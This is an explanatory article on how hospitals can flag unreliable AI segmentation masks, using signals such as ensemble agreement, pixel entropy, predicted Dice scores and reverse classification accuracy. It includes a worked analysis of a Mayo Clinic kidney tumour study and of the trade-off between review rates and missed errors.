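Once a hospital has a quality limit, it needs an agreement signal to use in place of the true Dice score on new scans. It can compare several masks of the same scan or average the model's uncertainty over pixels. It can also predict the Dice score with a second network, test the mask against older scans with known outlines, or measure how unusual the scan is.

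### Comparing several masks of one scan

With an ensemble of five models, software computes the Dice score for each of the ten pairs of masks, as a researcher does for five readers, and uses the average as the signal. If four models score 0.92 with each other, and the fifth, which also outlined a cyst, scores 0.40 with each of them, the average is 0.71 (six pairs at 0.92 and four at 0.40). A cut-off of 0.85 would flag this scan, even though the final mask usually combines all five and might well follow the four models that agree.

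An ensemble of five models takes about five times as much computing to train and run as a single model. Monte Carlo dropout avoids the extra training. Dropout switches off randomly chosen units of a network during training, so that the network does not depend too heavily on any of them. Developers normally turn it off after training. If they leave it on, the network produces a slightly different mask on each run, and software can compare these masks in pairs. The network needs dropout layers for this, and adding them can make its masks worse.

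Test-time augmentation works with almost any network. Software flips the scan or changes its brightness, runs the model on each version, undoes the flips and compares the masks. In all three methods, agreement between the masks stays high if every mask contains the same error. *SERA* (An, Xu and colleagues, 2026) makes this point for pairs of models.

### Averaging the uncertainty of pixels

A segmentation model gives each pixel a probability p of belonging to the tumour. Entropy turns this into a measure of uncertainty:

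entropy = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

The entropy is 1 when p is 0.5, and 0.08 when p is 0.99 or 0.01. Averaging it over all pixels gives one number for the whole scan. This signal takes almost no extra computation, because the model has already produced the probabilities.

However, average entropy depends on the size of the structure, because uncertain pixels lie mostly along its edge. *VALUES* (Kahl, Lüth and colleagues, 2024) criticises this weakness in earlier studies. A square of 10 × 10 pixels has 36 edge pixels and one of 40 × 40 has 156, so in images of the same size, the larger square would produce about four times the average entropy, even if both outlines were equally good. Software can reduce this effect by ignoring a band along the edge or by using only the least certain patch of the image, but neither method helps when the model is confident and wrong.

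A related problem is that background that is easy to classify can dilute the result. *Reliability analysis for BraTS-GoAT segmentation* (2026) therefore tests pixel probabilities only in and just around the tumour, leaving out the rest of the brain.

### Training a network to predict the Dice score

A second network can learn to estimate the Dice score from the scan and the mask. Training it requires many masks of known quality, including bad ones, which a good segmentation model rarely produces. In *Real-time Prediction of Segmentation Quality*, Robinson, Oktay and colleagues (2018) made bad masks on purpose. They segmented 4,882 manually outlined heart MR scans with random forests, an older type of model built from decision trees. Cutting the trees off at different depths gave 29,292 masks, from very poor to good. They then sampled equal numbers from each tenth of the Dice scale and trained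 the network on 12,880 of the sampled masks.

On 1,610 test masks, the predicted Dice score was off by 0.03 on average, and each prediction took 40 milliseconds on a graphics processor. The network correctly classified 97% of the masks as above or below a quality limit of 0.70. Its errors were larger among the better masks, where they matter most for a strict limit. For the heart muscle, the average error was 0.083 among masks with a true Dice score of at least 0.50.

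Robinson and colleagues warn that the network separates good masks from poor ones but cannot reliably distinguish two of similar quality. This is a serious drawback for a limit based on reader agreement, because if readers agree at 0.90 and most of a model's masks score between 0.85 and 0.95, the hospital needs to tell similar masks apart. The network may also have learned the typical errors of random forests, which another model might not make.

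*SegQC* (Specktor-Fadida, Ben-Sira and colleagues, 2024) instead trains a network to predict which voxels of a mask are wrong, and estimates the Dice score from those predictions. The predictions also show a reviewer where to look. On fetal MR scans, the method found 77% of the regions with errors in body outlines, but only 48% of the regions it marked were real errors.

Specktor-Fadida and colleagues also note that the difference between a mask and its reference contains both the model's error and ordinary reader disagreement. They tried to remove the disagreement by deleting a thin band along the edges from the training examples. Without such a step, a network trained on one reader's outlines learns to predict agreement with that reader.

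### Testing the mask on scans with known outlines

Reverse classification accuracy needs far fewer examples. *Reverse Classification Accuracy* (2017) introduced it with a simple hypothesis: a model built from a good mask should work well on at least some scans with known outlines, while one built from a poor mask should work badly on all of them. Robinson, Valindria and colleagues (2019), in *Automated quality control in image segmentation*, used a version based on aligning images:

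1. Collect 100 reference scans with outlines that experts have checked.
2. Stretch and shift each reference scan until its heart lines up with the heart on the new scan, and move the reference outline in the same way.
3. Compute the Dice score between each moved outline and the model's mask.
4. Take the highest of the 100 scores as the estimate of the mask's true Dice score.

The method uses the highest score because hearts vary in shape. A correct mask should fit at least one reference heart of similar shape, even if it doesn't resemble most of them. If it fits none, it is probably wrong.

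Robinson and colleagues tested this on 4,805 heart scans with manual outlines from UK Biobank, a large British health study. They again used random forests to produce masks of varying quality, and counted a mask as poor if its Dice score was below 0.70. The method classified 95% of the masks correctly, but accepting every mask would have been correct for 88%. The method caught 443 of the 589 poor masks (75%) and wrongly flagged 77 of the 4,216 good ones. Of the 4,285 masks it accepted, 146 (3.4%) were poor.

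Another test used 900 masks from a modern neural network. All 900 had a true Dice score of at least 0.70 for the whole heart, and the method accepted 898 of them. This shows that the method raises few false alarms on good masks, but not whether it would catch a failure of that network.

Robinson and colleagues call the limit of 0.70 "somewhat arbitrary" and say users would adjust it to their purpose. It did not come from reader agreement. The 95% figure would no longer apply to a stricter limit, because more masks would lie close to that limit, where small errors in the estimate change the decision.

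The calculation took 11 minutes per scan, which is acceptable overnight but too slow while the patient is still in the scanner. *ConfIC-RCA* (Cosarinsky, Billot and colleagues, 2025) replaced the image alignment with models that can segment a new image from a few examples, without further training. The model takes the new scan and its mask as the example, then outlines the reference scans. Software picks the reference scans that look most like the new one, so the method needs fewer of them.

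### Measuring distance from the training data

A model is more likely to fail on a scan unlike those it learned from. Software can describe each training scan by a list of numbers, called features, and measure how far a new scan lies from the average. The usual measure is the Mahalanobis distance,

d² = (e − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (e − μ)

where e holds the new scan's features, μ their averages in the training data, and Σ their variances and covariances. With a single feature, d is just the number of standard deviations from the average. If prostates in the training data have an average volume of 50 mL and a standard deviation of 15 mL, a volume of 95 mL has a distance of 3. With several features, the formula also takes account of how they vary together. A large volume combined with a short diameter gives a large distance, even if each value on its own is common.

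The signals differ a good deal in what a hospital must have before it can use them.

| Signal | What it needs | Computing for each new scan |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement within an ensemble | Several trained models | One run per model |
| Monte Carlo dropout | One model with dropout layers | Often 5 to 10 runs |
| Test-time augmentation | One model | One run per altered scan |
| Average pixel uncertainty | The model's pixel probabilities | Almost none |
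| Predicted Dice score | Many masks of known, varied quality | One run of a second network |
| Reverse classification accuracy | Perhaps 100 scans with trusted outlines | Minutes if it aligns images |
| Distance from training data | Features of the training scans | One calculation of features |

### Which signal finds the most failures

Most papers test their own method on one organ, so their results are hard to compare. *Comparative Benchmarking of Failure Detection Methods in Medical Image Segmentation* (Zenk, Zimmerer and colleagues, 2024) tested the main methods on the same six datasets. Five of them included test scans that differed from the training scans.

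| Structure | Training cases | Test cases | Distribution shift in the test cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain tumour, single slices | 939 | 1,565 | Artificial image defects in four-fifths |
| Brain tumour, 3D | 235 | 100 | More low-grade tumours |
| Heart | 190 | 450 | New scanner makers for 390 |
| Prostate | 26 | 92 | New institutions for 86 |
| COVID-19 lung lesions | 160 | 109 | New institutions for 70 |
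| Kidney tumour | 367 | 122 | None |

The kidney tumour and lung lesion scans are CT, and the rest are MR. The researchers did not add a shift to the kidney data because models already failed on enough of those scans.

Zenk and colleagues trained 25 models per dataset. They divided the training cases into five parts, left out one part at a time, and trained five networks on the other four, each from a different random starting point. Each group of five networks formed an ensemble, so they could repeat every comparison five times. They scored each signal by the average loss of Dice among accepted cases, averaged over all possible cut-offs.

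Pairwise Dice between ensemble members ranked best overall. Pairwise Dice between dropout runs ranked a close second, which makes it a reasonable choice for a hospital that cannot train five models. The advantage of pairwise Dice over the average entropy of a single network was large for some tasks, and could exceed 0.1 on the Dice scale for kidney tumours and COVID-19 lesions. The ranking changed little when the researchers measured errors by the distance between surfaces instead of by Dice.

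The network trained to predict Dice often came third but did much worse on the prostate and COVID-19 scans. It had very few training examples for the prostate. Unlike Robinson, Oktay and colleagues, the researchers also did not balance good and bad masks, so the benchmark may underrate this method. More complex ways of averaging pixel uncertainty usually beat the plain average, but none was best on every dataset.

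The Mahalanobis distance ranked first on most datasets at recognising scans that differed from the training data, but it was not among the best at finding bad masks. After a move to a new hospital, every scan is unfamiliar, but the model may still outline most of them well. The kidney scans had not shifted from the training data, and the model still failed on some of them. A hospital that flags unfamiliar scans would therefore review many good masks and miss bad ones on ordinary scans.

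### Tests on polyps, brains and prostates

The ensembles in the benchmark used networks of the same design. Gupta and Singla, whose polyp study flagged outlines when two models disagreed, also tested which kind of second model works best. They report the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen failure has a lower signal than a randomly chosen good outline. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect signal gives 1.

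A second model with the same design, trained separately, reached 0.923, and one with a different design reached 0.960. MedSAM, a general model for medical images, reached only 0.863, although its design also differed. MedSAM requires a box showing where to look, and that box came from the first model's outline. If the first model had marked the wrong place, MedSAM searched there too. A second model therefore has to work independently of the first, which a different design alone does not ensure.

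Empty masks account for part of these good results. In 177 images, the first model found no polyp while the model with a different design marked something, which counts as zero agreement. Without these images, the AUC of the best pair fell from 0.960 to 0.876. For the pair with the same design, removing images with an empty mask lowered the AUC from 0.923 to 0.783. When clinicians know that a structure is present, software can flag an empty mask without a second model, so the lower figures better reflect what agreement adds.

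Agreement on size alone was no better than chance in the polyp study, with an AUC of 0.463. Two models can mark equally large regions in different places. A hospital that only needs a tumour's volume should still compare the masks, not just the volumes.

A single network can sometimes match an ensemble. *Counterfactual Context Auditing for Glioma Segmentation Failure Detection Across MRI Datasets* (2026) tests how sensitive one network's outline of a brain tumour is to the surrounding context. As a signal of failure, this sensitivity reached an average AUC of 0.873, compared with 0.872 for an ensemble of three models and 0.836 for entropy. Combining sensitivity with entropy raised the AUC to 0.891. But on the largest test set, sensitivity alone had no clear advantage over the ensemble and was worse on two other measures.

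Joham, Guglielmo and colleagues (2026), in *Foundation Model and Radiomics Distance Scores for Post-Hoc Segmentation Failure Detection*, tested the Mahalanobis distance again with better features, taken from a foundation model, a large network trained on very many images without a specific task. On 86 prostate scans from five hospitals, they measured how much Dice each signal lost compared with a perfect ranking of the cases within each hospital. The distance lost 0.073 with features of the whole image, and 0.030 when the researchers drew the mask onto the image and used only features from the masked region. Pairwise Dice lost 0.037 and reverse classification accuracy 0.022, but with so few scans the differences between the last three losses are uncertain. Features of the whole image mostly reflect how a hospital's scans look, which may also explain the weak result for distance in the earlier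 benchmark.

The same study shows how pooling scans from different hospitals can make a signal look more useful than it is. The model's average Dice score was 0.18 at one hospital and 0.89 at another. In a pooled test, a signal that only identified the hospital would rank most of the failures correctly, but it would not help either hospital choose which scans to review. A hospital should therefore test a signal only on its own scans.

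A signal that ranks patients well may still rank masks of the same patient poorly. In *Medical Image Segmentation Is Now Just Another Coding Task*, Cao, Chen and colleagues (2026) had AI coding agents write segmentation programs and then correct the resulting masks. In one experiment, each agent first spent an hour training its own network to predict Dice. The rank correlation between predicted and true Dice (1 is a perfect ranking) was 0.66 to 0.88 across cases, but only 0.25 across revisions of the same case.

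The predictions hardly helped the agents. Of 38 failed masks, they repaired 11 with the predicted scores, 10 with no scores and 36 with the true scores. Cao and colleagues attribute the small gain to training on artificially damaged masks, which are easy to tell from clean ones. A hospital could use such a signal to choose scans for review, but should not rely on it to check whether a correction has improved a mask.

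### Why a human Dice value may be the wrong cut-off

All these tests measure how well a signal ranks cases. Ranking is enough for a hospital that can review 20 of every 100 scans, because it picks the 20 with the lowest signal. As Zenk and colleagues point out, this only requires a signal that rises with quality. Squaring every value, for example, would not change which 20 scans a person reviews.

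A cut-off taken from reader agreement depends on the actual values of the agreement scores. If readers agree at 0.87 and the hospital flags every scan on which its models agree at less than 0.87, it is assuming that agreement of 0.87 between models means a true Dice score of about 0.87.

Models may agree more than readers do, because they learn largely from the same outlines. Ensembles often come from cross-validation, in which each of five models trains on a different four-fifths of the data. With 100 scans, each model trains on 80 and shares 60 of them, or 75%, with any other model. All five models in Zenk and colleagues' ensembles trained on the same scans and differed only in their random starting points and other chance effects of training.

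The signal can also be too low, because pairwise Dice compares individual models, while the hospital uses their combined mask, which is often better than any one of them. The readers of the Wilms tumour scans likewise agreed better with their consensus than with each other. Because the signal can be wrong in either direction, no fixed correction will work for every ensemble. On one COVID-19 scan, Zenk and colleagues found that pairwise Dice "differs substantially from the true DSC" (the Dice score), though they note that this need not harm the ranking.

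The UK Biobank study shows how much a mismatch can matter. Reverse classification accuracy gave estimates about 0.27 too low on average for the heart muscle in the neural network's 900 masks. With the limit of 0.70, it classified only 5% of these masks correctly and would have sent nearly all the good ones to review. The heart muscle is a thin wall, so even a well-aligned outline from another person's heart overlaps with it poorly. When Robinson and colleagues instead used the average distance between surfaces, with a limit of 2 mm, they classified all 900 masks correctly.

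### Converting the signal into a true Dice score

A hospital can check the scale on local scans that its readers have outlined. These should be a random sample of the scans the hospital receives, and none of the models can have been trained on them, since that would raise both the models' agreement and their true Dice scores. For each scan, software runs the full ensemble, records the signal, and computes the Dice score between the final mask and the reference mask.

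Suppose a hospital does this for 100 scans, with a quality limit of 0.85, and gets these results:

| Agreement between models | Scans | Average true Dice | Scans below the limit of 0.85 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 or more | 50 | 0.91 | 2 |
| 0.90 to 0.95 | 30 | 0.86 | 10 |
| 0.85 to 0.90 | 12 | 0.79 | 10 |
| Below 0.85 | 8 | 0.60 | 8 |

The signal ranks the scans well, but its values are too high. If the hospital used 0.85 as the flagging cut-off too, it would review 8 scans and miss 22 of the 30 bad masks. With a cut-off of 0.95, it would review 50 scans and miss 2 bad masks.

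Instead of using broad groups, the hospital can fit a curve that predicts the true Dice score from the signal. The curve should be constrained so that more agreement never lowers the predicted score. The natural cut-off, where the curve crosses 0.85, is risky because the curve shows an average, and perhaps half of the scans at that point would have a true Dice score below 0.85.

A safer cut-off allows for the error of the prediction. Cosarinsky and colleagues do this with split conformal prediction, which uses past errors to put a range around a new estimate. Since a hospital cares only about masks that are worse than predicted, it can use a one-sided version:

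1. Fit the curve on one set of outlined scans, and keep a second set, for example of 99 scans, for this check.
2. For each scan in the second set, subtract the true Dice score from the predicted one. A large positive result means that the prediction was much too optimistic.
3. Sort the 99 differences and take the 90th smallest, because 0.9 × (99 + 1) = 90. Suppose it is 0.06.
4. For a new scan, subtract 0.06 from the predicted Dice score to get a lower bound.

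With a quality limit of 0.85, the hospital accepts a mask only if its predicted Dice score is at least 0.91. It then finds the level of agreement that corresponds to 0.91 on the curve and uses that as the flagging cut-off.

On average, at least 90% of new scans will have a true Dice score no lower than their bound. Any bad mask that the hospital accepts must have a true score below its bound, so on average at most 10% of all scans can be both bad and accepted. The percentage of bad masks among accepted scans can be higher. If the hospital accepts only half of its scans, up to 20% of those could be bad.

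In this simple version, every scan has the same margin of 0.06. Cosarinsky and colleagues make the range depend on how much the scores from different reference scans vary, so it can be wider when the estimate is less certain. They tested the method on ten segmentation tasks.

The 90% figure holds only if the new scans come from the same mix as those used for the check. If that mix or the model changes, the same level of agreement may correspond to a different true Dice score, so the hospital has to outline a new set of scans and fit the curve again.

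## A worked case: flagging kidney tumour outlines at the Mayo Clinic

The simplest way to set a flagging cut-off is to use the human value directly, without converting it. Gottlich and colleagues did this for kidney tumours, using human values taken from other studies. Their paper reports how many scans this cut-off flags for review and the average quality of the remaining outlines.

### The scans and the five models

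The researchers used 350 CT scans and 350 MR scans of patients who had surgery for a kidney tumour at the Mayo Clinic. Everyone in the CT group had a whole kidney removed, whereas many in the MR group had only part of one removed. Two urologic oncology fellows (doctors in specialist training) outlined the tumours. The paper does not report how well the two fellows agreed.

For each scan type, the researchers kept 50 scans for testing and trained on the other 300 with nnU-Net, a widely used program that configures a segmentation network automatically. nnU-Net trains five models by cross-validation and averages their probabilities for each voxel to produce the final mask. Users often train these five models anyway, so comparing them requires no extra training.

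For each test scan, software takes the mean, median, minimum or maximum of the ten pairwise Dice scores between the models' outlines. It flags the scan if the result is below 0.825 for MR or 0.90 for CT.

Gottlich and colleagues tried all four summaries, which differ in how much disagreement they allow before flagging a scan. The maximum flags a scan only if every pair of models scores below the cut-off, while the minimum flags it if any pair does. The median of ten scores is the average of the fifth and sixth, so it does not reflect disagreement from a single model, which lowers only four of the ten. In the earlier example where one of five models also outlined a cyst, the mean was 0.71 and the minimum 0.40, but the median and maximum were both 0.92. With a cut-off of 0.90, only the mean and minimum would flag that scan.

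The researchers also ran the CT models on KiTS21, a public set of 300 CT scans, to test the method under distribution shift. All of these scans show the kidneys shortly after an injection of contrast agent, whereas the Mayo Clinic's scans were a mix of contrast phases and scans without contrast. KiTS21 also includes patients who had only part of a kidney removed, and its tumours are smaller, with a median volume of 67 mL compared with 213 mL in the Mayo Clinic's scans.

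### How many scans the method flagged

Without flagging, the average Dice score was 0.76 on the MR test scans, 0.85 on the CT test scans and 0.67 on KiTS21. The table gives the results for each summary.

| Test set | Summary | Flagged | Mean Dice, flagged | Mean Dice, accepted (SD) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR (50 scans) | Maximum | 4 | 0.00 | 0.82 (0.15) |
| | Median | 8 | 0.28 | 0.85 (0.09) |
| | Mean | 17 | 0.53 | 0.87 (0.07) |
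| | Minimum | 20 | 0.57 | 0.87 (0.08) |
| CT (50 scans) | Maximum | 4 | 0.32 | 0.89 (0.10) |
| | Median | 8 | 0.52 | 0.91 (0.08) |
| | Mean | 9 | 0.57 | 0.91 (0.08) |
| | Minimum | 12 | 0.61 | 0.92 (0.05) |
| KiTS21 (300 scans) | Maximum | 74 | 0.16 | 0.85 (0.17) |
| | Median | 122 | 0.37 | 0.89 (0.10) |
| | Mean | 130 | 0.41 | 0.89 (0.11) |
| | Minimum | 162 | 0.49 | 0.91 (0.07) |

The KiTS21 result is the most impressive. The average Dice score was 0.18 lower than on the Mayo Clinic's own CT scans, but among accepted scans it was only 0.02 lower when the median was used as the summary. The method kept the quality of accepted outlines nearly constant by sending 41% of scans to review instead of 16%. A hospital that saw its review rate jump like this would also learn that its model does not suit the new scans, and staff could then look for the cause. Gottlich and colleagues mention this as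 a second use of the method.

On MR, the mean flagged more than twice as many scans as the median, probably partly because a single model often disagreed with the other four, as in the cyst example. The two gave much more similar results on CT and KiTS21.

### Thirteen scans that disappeared

In the preprint, Gottlich and colleagues flagged 87, 135, 143 and 175 KiTS21 scans with the maximum, median, mean and minimum, respectively. Each count is 13 lower in the journal version, which gives no reason for the change.

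Judging by the averages, the journal version probably left the 13 extra scans out of the calculation altogether, so its figures describe 287 scans instead of 300. With the maximum, the Dice scores of the flagged scans add up to about 11 in both versions (87 × 0.13 and 74 × 0.155), so the 13 extra scans must have scored close to zero. If the journal version had counted them as accepted, the average for accepted scans with the median would have dropped from 0.89 to about 0.83, but it stayed at 0.89.

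One possible reason is that all five models found no tumour in these scans. The Dice score of two empty masks is undefined, and some software silently drops undefined values. In a hospital, these would be among the most important scans to review, because every patient in the dataset had a tumour. Counting them as flagged raises the review rate for the median from 41% to 45%. A hospital that uses this method should decide in advance how to handle empty masks.

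### What the extra reviews find

The published averages also show the quality of the extra scans that a stricter summary flags. The minimum can never be higher than the median, so it flags every scan that the median flags. On MR, the minimum flagged 20 scans with an average of 0.57 (a total of 11.4), and the median flagged 8 with an average of 0.28 (a total of 2.24). The 12 additional scans therefore total 9.16, an average of about 0.76.

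The same subtraction works for the step from the maximum to the median. It gives the following groups, with the number of scans and their average Dice score:

| Test set | Flagged by the maximum | Added by the median | Added by the minimum | Never flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR | 4 at 0.00 | 4 at 0.56 | 12 at 0.76 | 30 at 0.87 |
| CT | 4 at 0.32 | 4 at 0.72 | 4 at 0.79 | 38 at 0.92 |
| KiTS21 | 74 at 0.16 | 48 at 0.70 | 40 at 0.86 | 138 at 0.91 |

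These figures are approximate because the published averages are rounded. The 0.76 for MR could be off by about 0.01 and the 0.86 for KiTS21 by about 0.04. If the journal did leave out 13 KiTS21 scans, the last group has 125 scans instead of 138.

The first reviews are the most valuable. In all four MR scans flagged by the maximum, the final mask missed the tumour completely. If a reviewer improved every flagged outline to the human level, a Dice score of 0.825, each of these four reviews would raise a scan's score by 0.83, each of the next four by about 0.27, and each of the last 12 by about 0.06. On KiTS21, with a human level of 0.90, the gain per review falls from 0.75 to 0.20 and then to 0.04.

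However, averages can hide a few serious errors. On CT, the four extra scans flagged by the minimum averaged 0.79, not far below the accepted scans, but leaving them out reduced the standard deviation of the accepted scores from 0.08 to 0.05. This suggests that at least one of the four scored much lower than 0.79. Whether the minimum is worth the extra reviews depends on how much harm an outline that poor could do.

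### Bad outlines that the method accepted

Gottlich and colleagues used the human value as the quality limit too, so they could sort every scan into one of four groups:

| | True Dice below the limit | True Dice above the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement below the cut-off | Correct flag | Unnecessary review |
| Agreement above the cut-off | Missed error | Correctly accepted |

They consider missed errors the worst outcome, because a poor outline could affect a patient's care without anyone having checked it. Unnecessary reviews worry them less, as long as there are few, because a person can quickly confirm that an outline is good.

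The paper charts these groups for the median, but its averages and standard deviations prove that the method missed some errors. The 42 accepted MR outlines had an average Dice score of 0.85. If all of them had scored between the limit of 0.825 and the maximum of 1, their standard deviation could have been at most √(0.025 × 0.15) = 0.06. It was 0.09, so at least one outline must have been below the limit. The same calculation gives a maximum of 0.03 for the accepted CT outlines, whose standard deviation was 0.08. On KiTS21, the accepted outlines averaged 0.89, below the limit of 0.90.

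Although the accepted outlines averaged above the human level, some may fall short of it, and the number of missed errors could be substantial. If the accepted scores followed a bell curve, about 16 of the 42 MR outlines and 19 of the 42 CT outlines would be below the limit. The true numbers are probably lower, because Dice scores tend to bunch near the top with a few very low values. Many of the missed outlines may also be only slightly below the limit, which would matter little.

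### Lowering the cut-off

Gottlich and colleagues repeated the KiTS21 test with cut-offs of 0.86 and 0.81, which are about 95% and 90% of the original 0.90. (The paper swaps the two percentages.) As expected, the lower cut-offs flagged fewer scans and missed more errors. The researchers conclude that developers can tune the cut-off to a specific task while training the model.

Such a test is easier to interpret if the quality limit stays fixed while the cut-off changes. Suppose an outline has a true Dice score of 0.88 and the models agree at 0.87. If the quality limit and the cut-off are both 0.90, the outline is bad and the method correctly flags it. If only the cut-off drops to 0.86, the method wrongly accepts the outline. If the quality limit drops to 0.86 as well, the method still accepts the outline, but this is now correct because the outline counts as good. The paper uses the word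 "threshold" for both numbers, so a hospital that repeats the analysis should distinguish between them.

### How strong the evidence is

The signal clearly helps to find poor outlines. Removing the eight MR scans that the median flagged raised the average to 0.85, whereas removing eight at random would have left it at about 0.76. But any signal that finds some of the worst outlines would raise the average in this way, so the rise does not show that this signal is better than another. Gottlich and colleagues did not compare it with a simpler one, such as flagging the smallest tumours.

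That comparison would have been useful because the flagged KiTS21 tumours tended to be smaller than those in the training set, and a fixed Dice cut-off is stricter for small structures. If two models draw a tumour with radii that differ by 2 mm, their Dice score is about 0.88 for a typical KiTS21 tumour, which the method flags, and about 0.92 for a typical tumour from the Mayo Clinic's CT set, which it accepts. Size cannot explain all of the disagreement, though, because the 122 flagged outlines had an average Dice score of 0.37, far lower than a slight error along the edge of a small tumour would produce.

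The test sets from the Mayo Clinic are also small. Flagging 8 of 50 scans is a review rate of 16%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 8% to 29%. A hospital that staffed for 16% could have almost twice as many reviews as it expected.

The choice of summary adds to this uncertainty. The preprint recommends the minimum, while the journal's abstract highlights the median. The researchers compared all four summaries on the test scans, and the one that performs best on 50 scans probably does so partly by chance. A hospital should choose the summary and the cut-off on one set of scans, then measure the review rate and missed errors on another.

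Nobody corrected the flagged outlines, because the study was retrospective. The average Dice score on KiTS21 rises from 0.67 to 0.89 because 122 flagged scans are left out, and those patients would still need an outline. If reviewers redrew all 122 outlines to a Dice score of 0.90, the average for the full set would also be about 0.89, but it would stay at 0.67 if they approved the outlines without changes. Gottlich and colleagues consider it essential to test the method in real time, in a prospective study, before clinical use.

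They also warn that the method cannot compensate for poor training data, because all five models may learn the same mistake from it. They are especially concerned about datasets that reflect an existing bias against some patients, so they plan to check whether flagging rates differ by characteristics such as ethnicity. The earlier reservations about borrowed human values and the scale of the agreement signal also apply to these results.

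### Later tests of the same signal

Other researchers have since confirmed that disagreement between five models is a good signal. In a benchmark by Zenk and colleagues, for example, pairwise Dice ranked best. But the benchmark also includes a kidney scan in which all the models marked the same wrong region, so the error would have gone unnoticed.

Hémon, Boussot and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test in *IMPACT-Seg*. They trained five models to outline 126 structures throughout the body and tested them on 247 CT and 253 MR scans from an outside dataset. For each voxel, they computed the share of models that disagreed with the majority, then averaged this over each structure. They counted an outline as a failure if its Dice score was below 0.70. Average disagreement detected failures with an AUC of 0.92 to 0.94, compared with 0.60 to 0.83 for the average entropy of a single model. Reviewing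 the 20% of structures with the most disagreement would have caught 75% of the failures for one type of network and 81% for another.

Hémon and colleagues also compared disagreement with size, which the Mayo Clinic study did not do. Flagging the smallest structures worked fairly well, with an AUC of 0.77 to 0.85. But among structures of similar size, volume was a weak signal (0.57 to 0.70), while disagreement still worked very well (0.89 to 0.95). This makes it less likely that the Mayo Clinic's method only picked out small tumours.

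Hémon and colleagues' method could not score structures that the final mask missed entirely, because there was no marked region to average the disagreement over. This affected 75 structures for one network and 88 for the other. They count these as undetectable failures and leave them out of the AUC.

Neither study used reader agreement to set a cut-off. Zenk and colleagues averaged over all possible cut-offs, and Hémon and colleagues say their cut-offs still need validation for clinical use. The studies therefore support the Mayo Clinic's choice of signal, but not its use of 0.90 or 0.825 as the cut-off.

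*Assessing the robustness of an artificial intelligence segmentation model*, a study of heart MR scans, sets limits for outlines based on how much readers differ, with separate tolerances for the measurements derived from those outlines. On average, large discrepancies affected fewer than one image slice per patient for each type of outline. The study uses this figure to estimate how much manual correction the model would need overall, whereas a flagging method has to pick out the individual scans that need it.

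### Current practice at the Mayo Clinic

*State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026), which shares two authors with the flagging study, reports that the Mayo Clinic now uses 17 imaging algorithms of its own. People remain involved in the use of all 17. For four of the segmentation tools, imaging specialists check and correct the outlines before a clinician sees them. For four other tools, radiologists can accept a result, send it for correction or reject it. The team also tracks how often each tool runs, when it fails, whether scanner settings have changed and what users report. The paper does not mention disagreement between models as a monitoring method.

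Checking every outline can still save time. For a tool that outlines arteries in the head and neck, Cook and colleagues report a median turnaround of 19 minutes when specialists could start from the AI's outline, compared with 44 minutes when the tool failed and they had to start from scratch.

One of the 17 tools finds and outlines kidney tumours on CT. It has been in limited use since April 2024 and processes about 59 scans a week. In the flagging study, flagging at the median sent 16% of the clinic's own CT scans and 41% of the KiTS21 scans for review. If the same rates applied to this tool's scans, a person would review about 9 a week at the lower rate or about 24 at the higher one.

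## Trading the number of reviews against the errors that remain

Reviewing 24 kidney scans a week instead of 9 makes sense only if the 15 extra reviews catch enough bad outlines. To find out, a hospital can take scans with reference masks and count, for each possible cut-off, how many scans a person would review and how many bad outlines the hospital would accept without review.

### Selective risk and generalized risk

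Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, describe this trade-off with coverage and selective risk, which is the error rate among accepted results. Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, add generalized risk, which counts the same errors but divides them by all results:

selective risk = bad results accepted / results accepted

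generalized risk = bad results accepted / all results

Suppose a hospital tests its model on 1,000 scans and finds 100 bad outlines. It then tries two cut-offs:

| Cut-off | Bad flagged | Good flagged | Accepted | Bad accepted | Selective risk | Generalized risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 1,000 | 100 | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| Looser | 70 | 90 | 840 | 30 | 3.6% | 3.0% |
| Stricter | 90 | 310 | 600 | 10 | 1.7% | 1.0% |

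The looser cut-off finds 70 bad outlines in 160 reviews, or 2.3 reviews per bad outline. The stricter one adds 240 reviews and finds 20 more, or 12 reviews per additional bad outline. Finding the last 10 would mean reviewing the other 600 scans, or 60 reviews per bad outline.

Selective risk is useful to a surgeon judging how likely an accepted outline is to be bad, while a manager tracking how many bad outlines get through per 1,000 scans needs generalized risk. Moving to the stricter of the two cut-offs cuts generalized risk by two-thirds but selective risk by only about half, because the hospital also accepts fewer scans.

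Selective risk can even rise when the cut-off gets stricter. Suppose the models make the same mistake on the last 10 bad scans, and so agree almost perfectly. If the hospital accepted only the 100 scans with the highest agreement, those 10 would be among them, and selective risk would be back at 10%. Generalized risk cannot rise this way, because a stricter cut-off only removes scans from the accepted group.

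Both measures also work without a quality limit. Zenk and colleagues use 1 minus the Dice score as the loss for each scan, partly because a limit is hard to set when nobody knows how much readers differ. The drawback is that ten outlines with a Dice score of 0.90 count as much as one that misses the tumour completely. A hospital that has done a reader study can set a limit and count the outlines that fall below it instead.

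### The risk–coverage curve

Plotting selective risk against coverage for every possible cut-off gives the risk–coverage curve. In the example, the curve ends at a risk of 10%, where the hospital accepts every outline. If the signal were useless, the curve would be flat at 10%. A perfect signal would keep the risk at zero up to a coverage of 90%, because the hospital would accept all the good outlines first. The risk would then climb to 10% as it accepted the bad ones.

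The area under this curve is the average selective risk over all levels of coverage, so lower is better. The area would be 0.10 for the useless signal and about 0.005 for the perfect one. *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* (Zhou, Van Landeghem and colleagues) describes it as the foremost measure for comparing such systems.

Traub and colleagues object that the area under the selective risk-coverage curve gives far too much weight to errors with high confidence. Suppose one of the 1,000 scans is bad and ranks in the middle for agreement. Moving it to the top would increase its contribution to the area about elevenfold, because it would then count at every level of coverage, including those where the hospital accepts only a handful of scans. With generalized risk instead of selective risk, its contribution would only double. When Traub and colleagues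 compared 13 confidence signals on six datasets, switching to generalized risk changed the ranking of the signals on five datasets.

Either area can help researchers compare signals, but a hospital will use a single cut-off. A signal with the better area may still be worse at the review rate the hospital can manage, so the hospital should compare the curves at that rate.

### Human value, capacity or cost

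This method sets the cut-off at the level of agreement between human readers, such as 0.85. The number of reviews then depends on how often agreement between the models falls below that cut-off, which differed greatly between the two sets of CT scans in the Mayo Clinic study.

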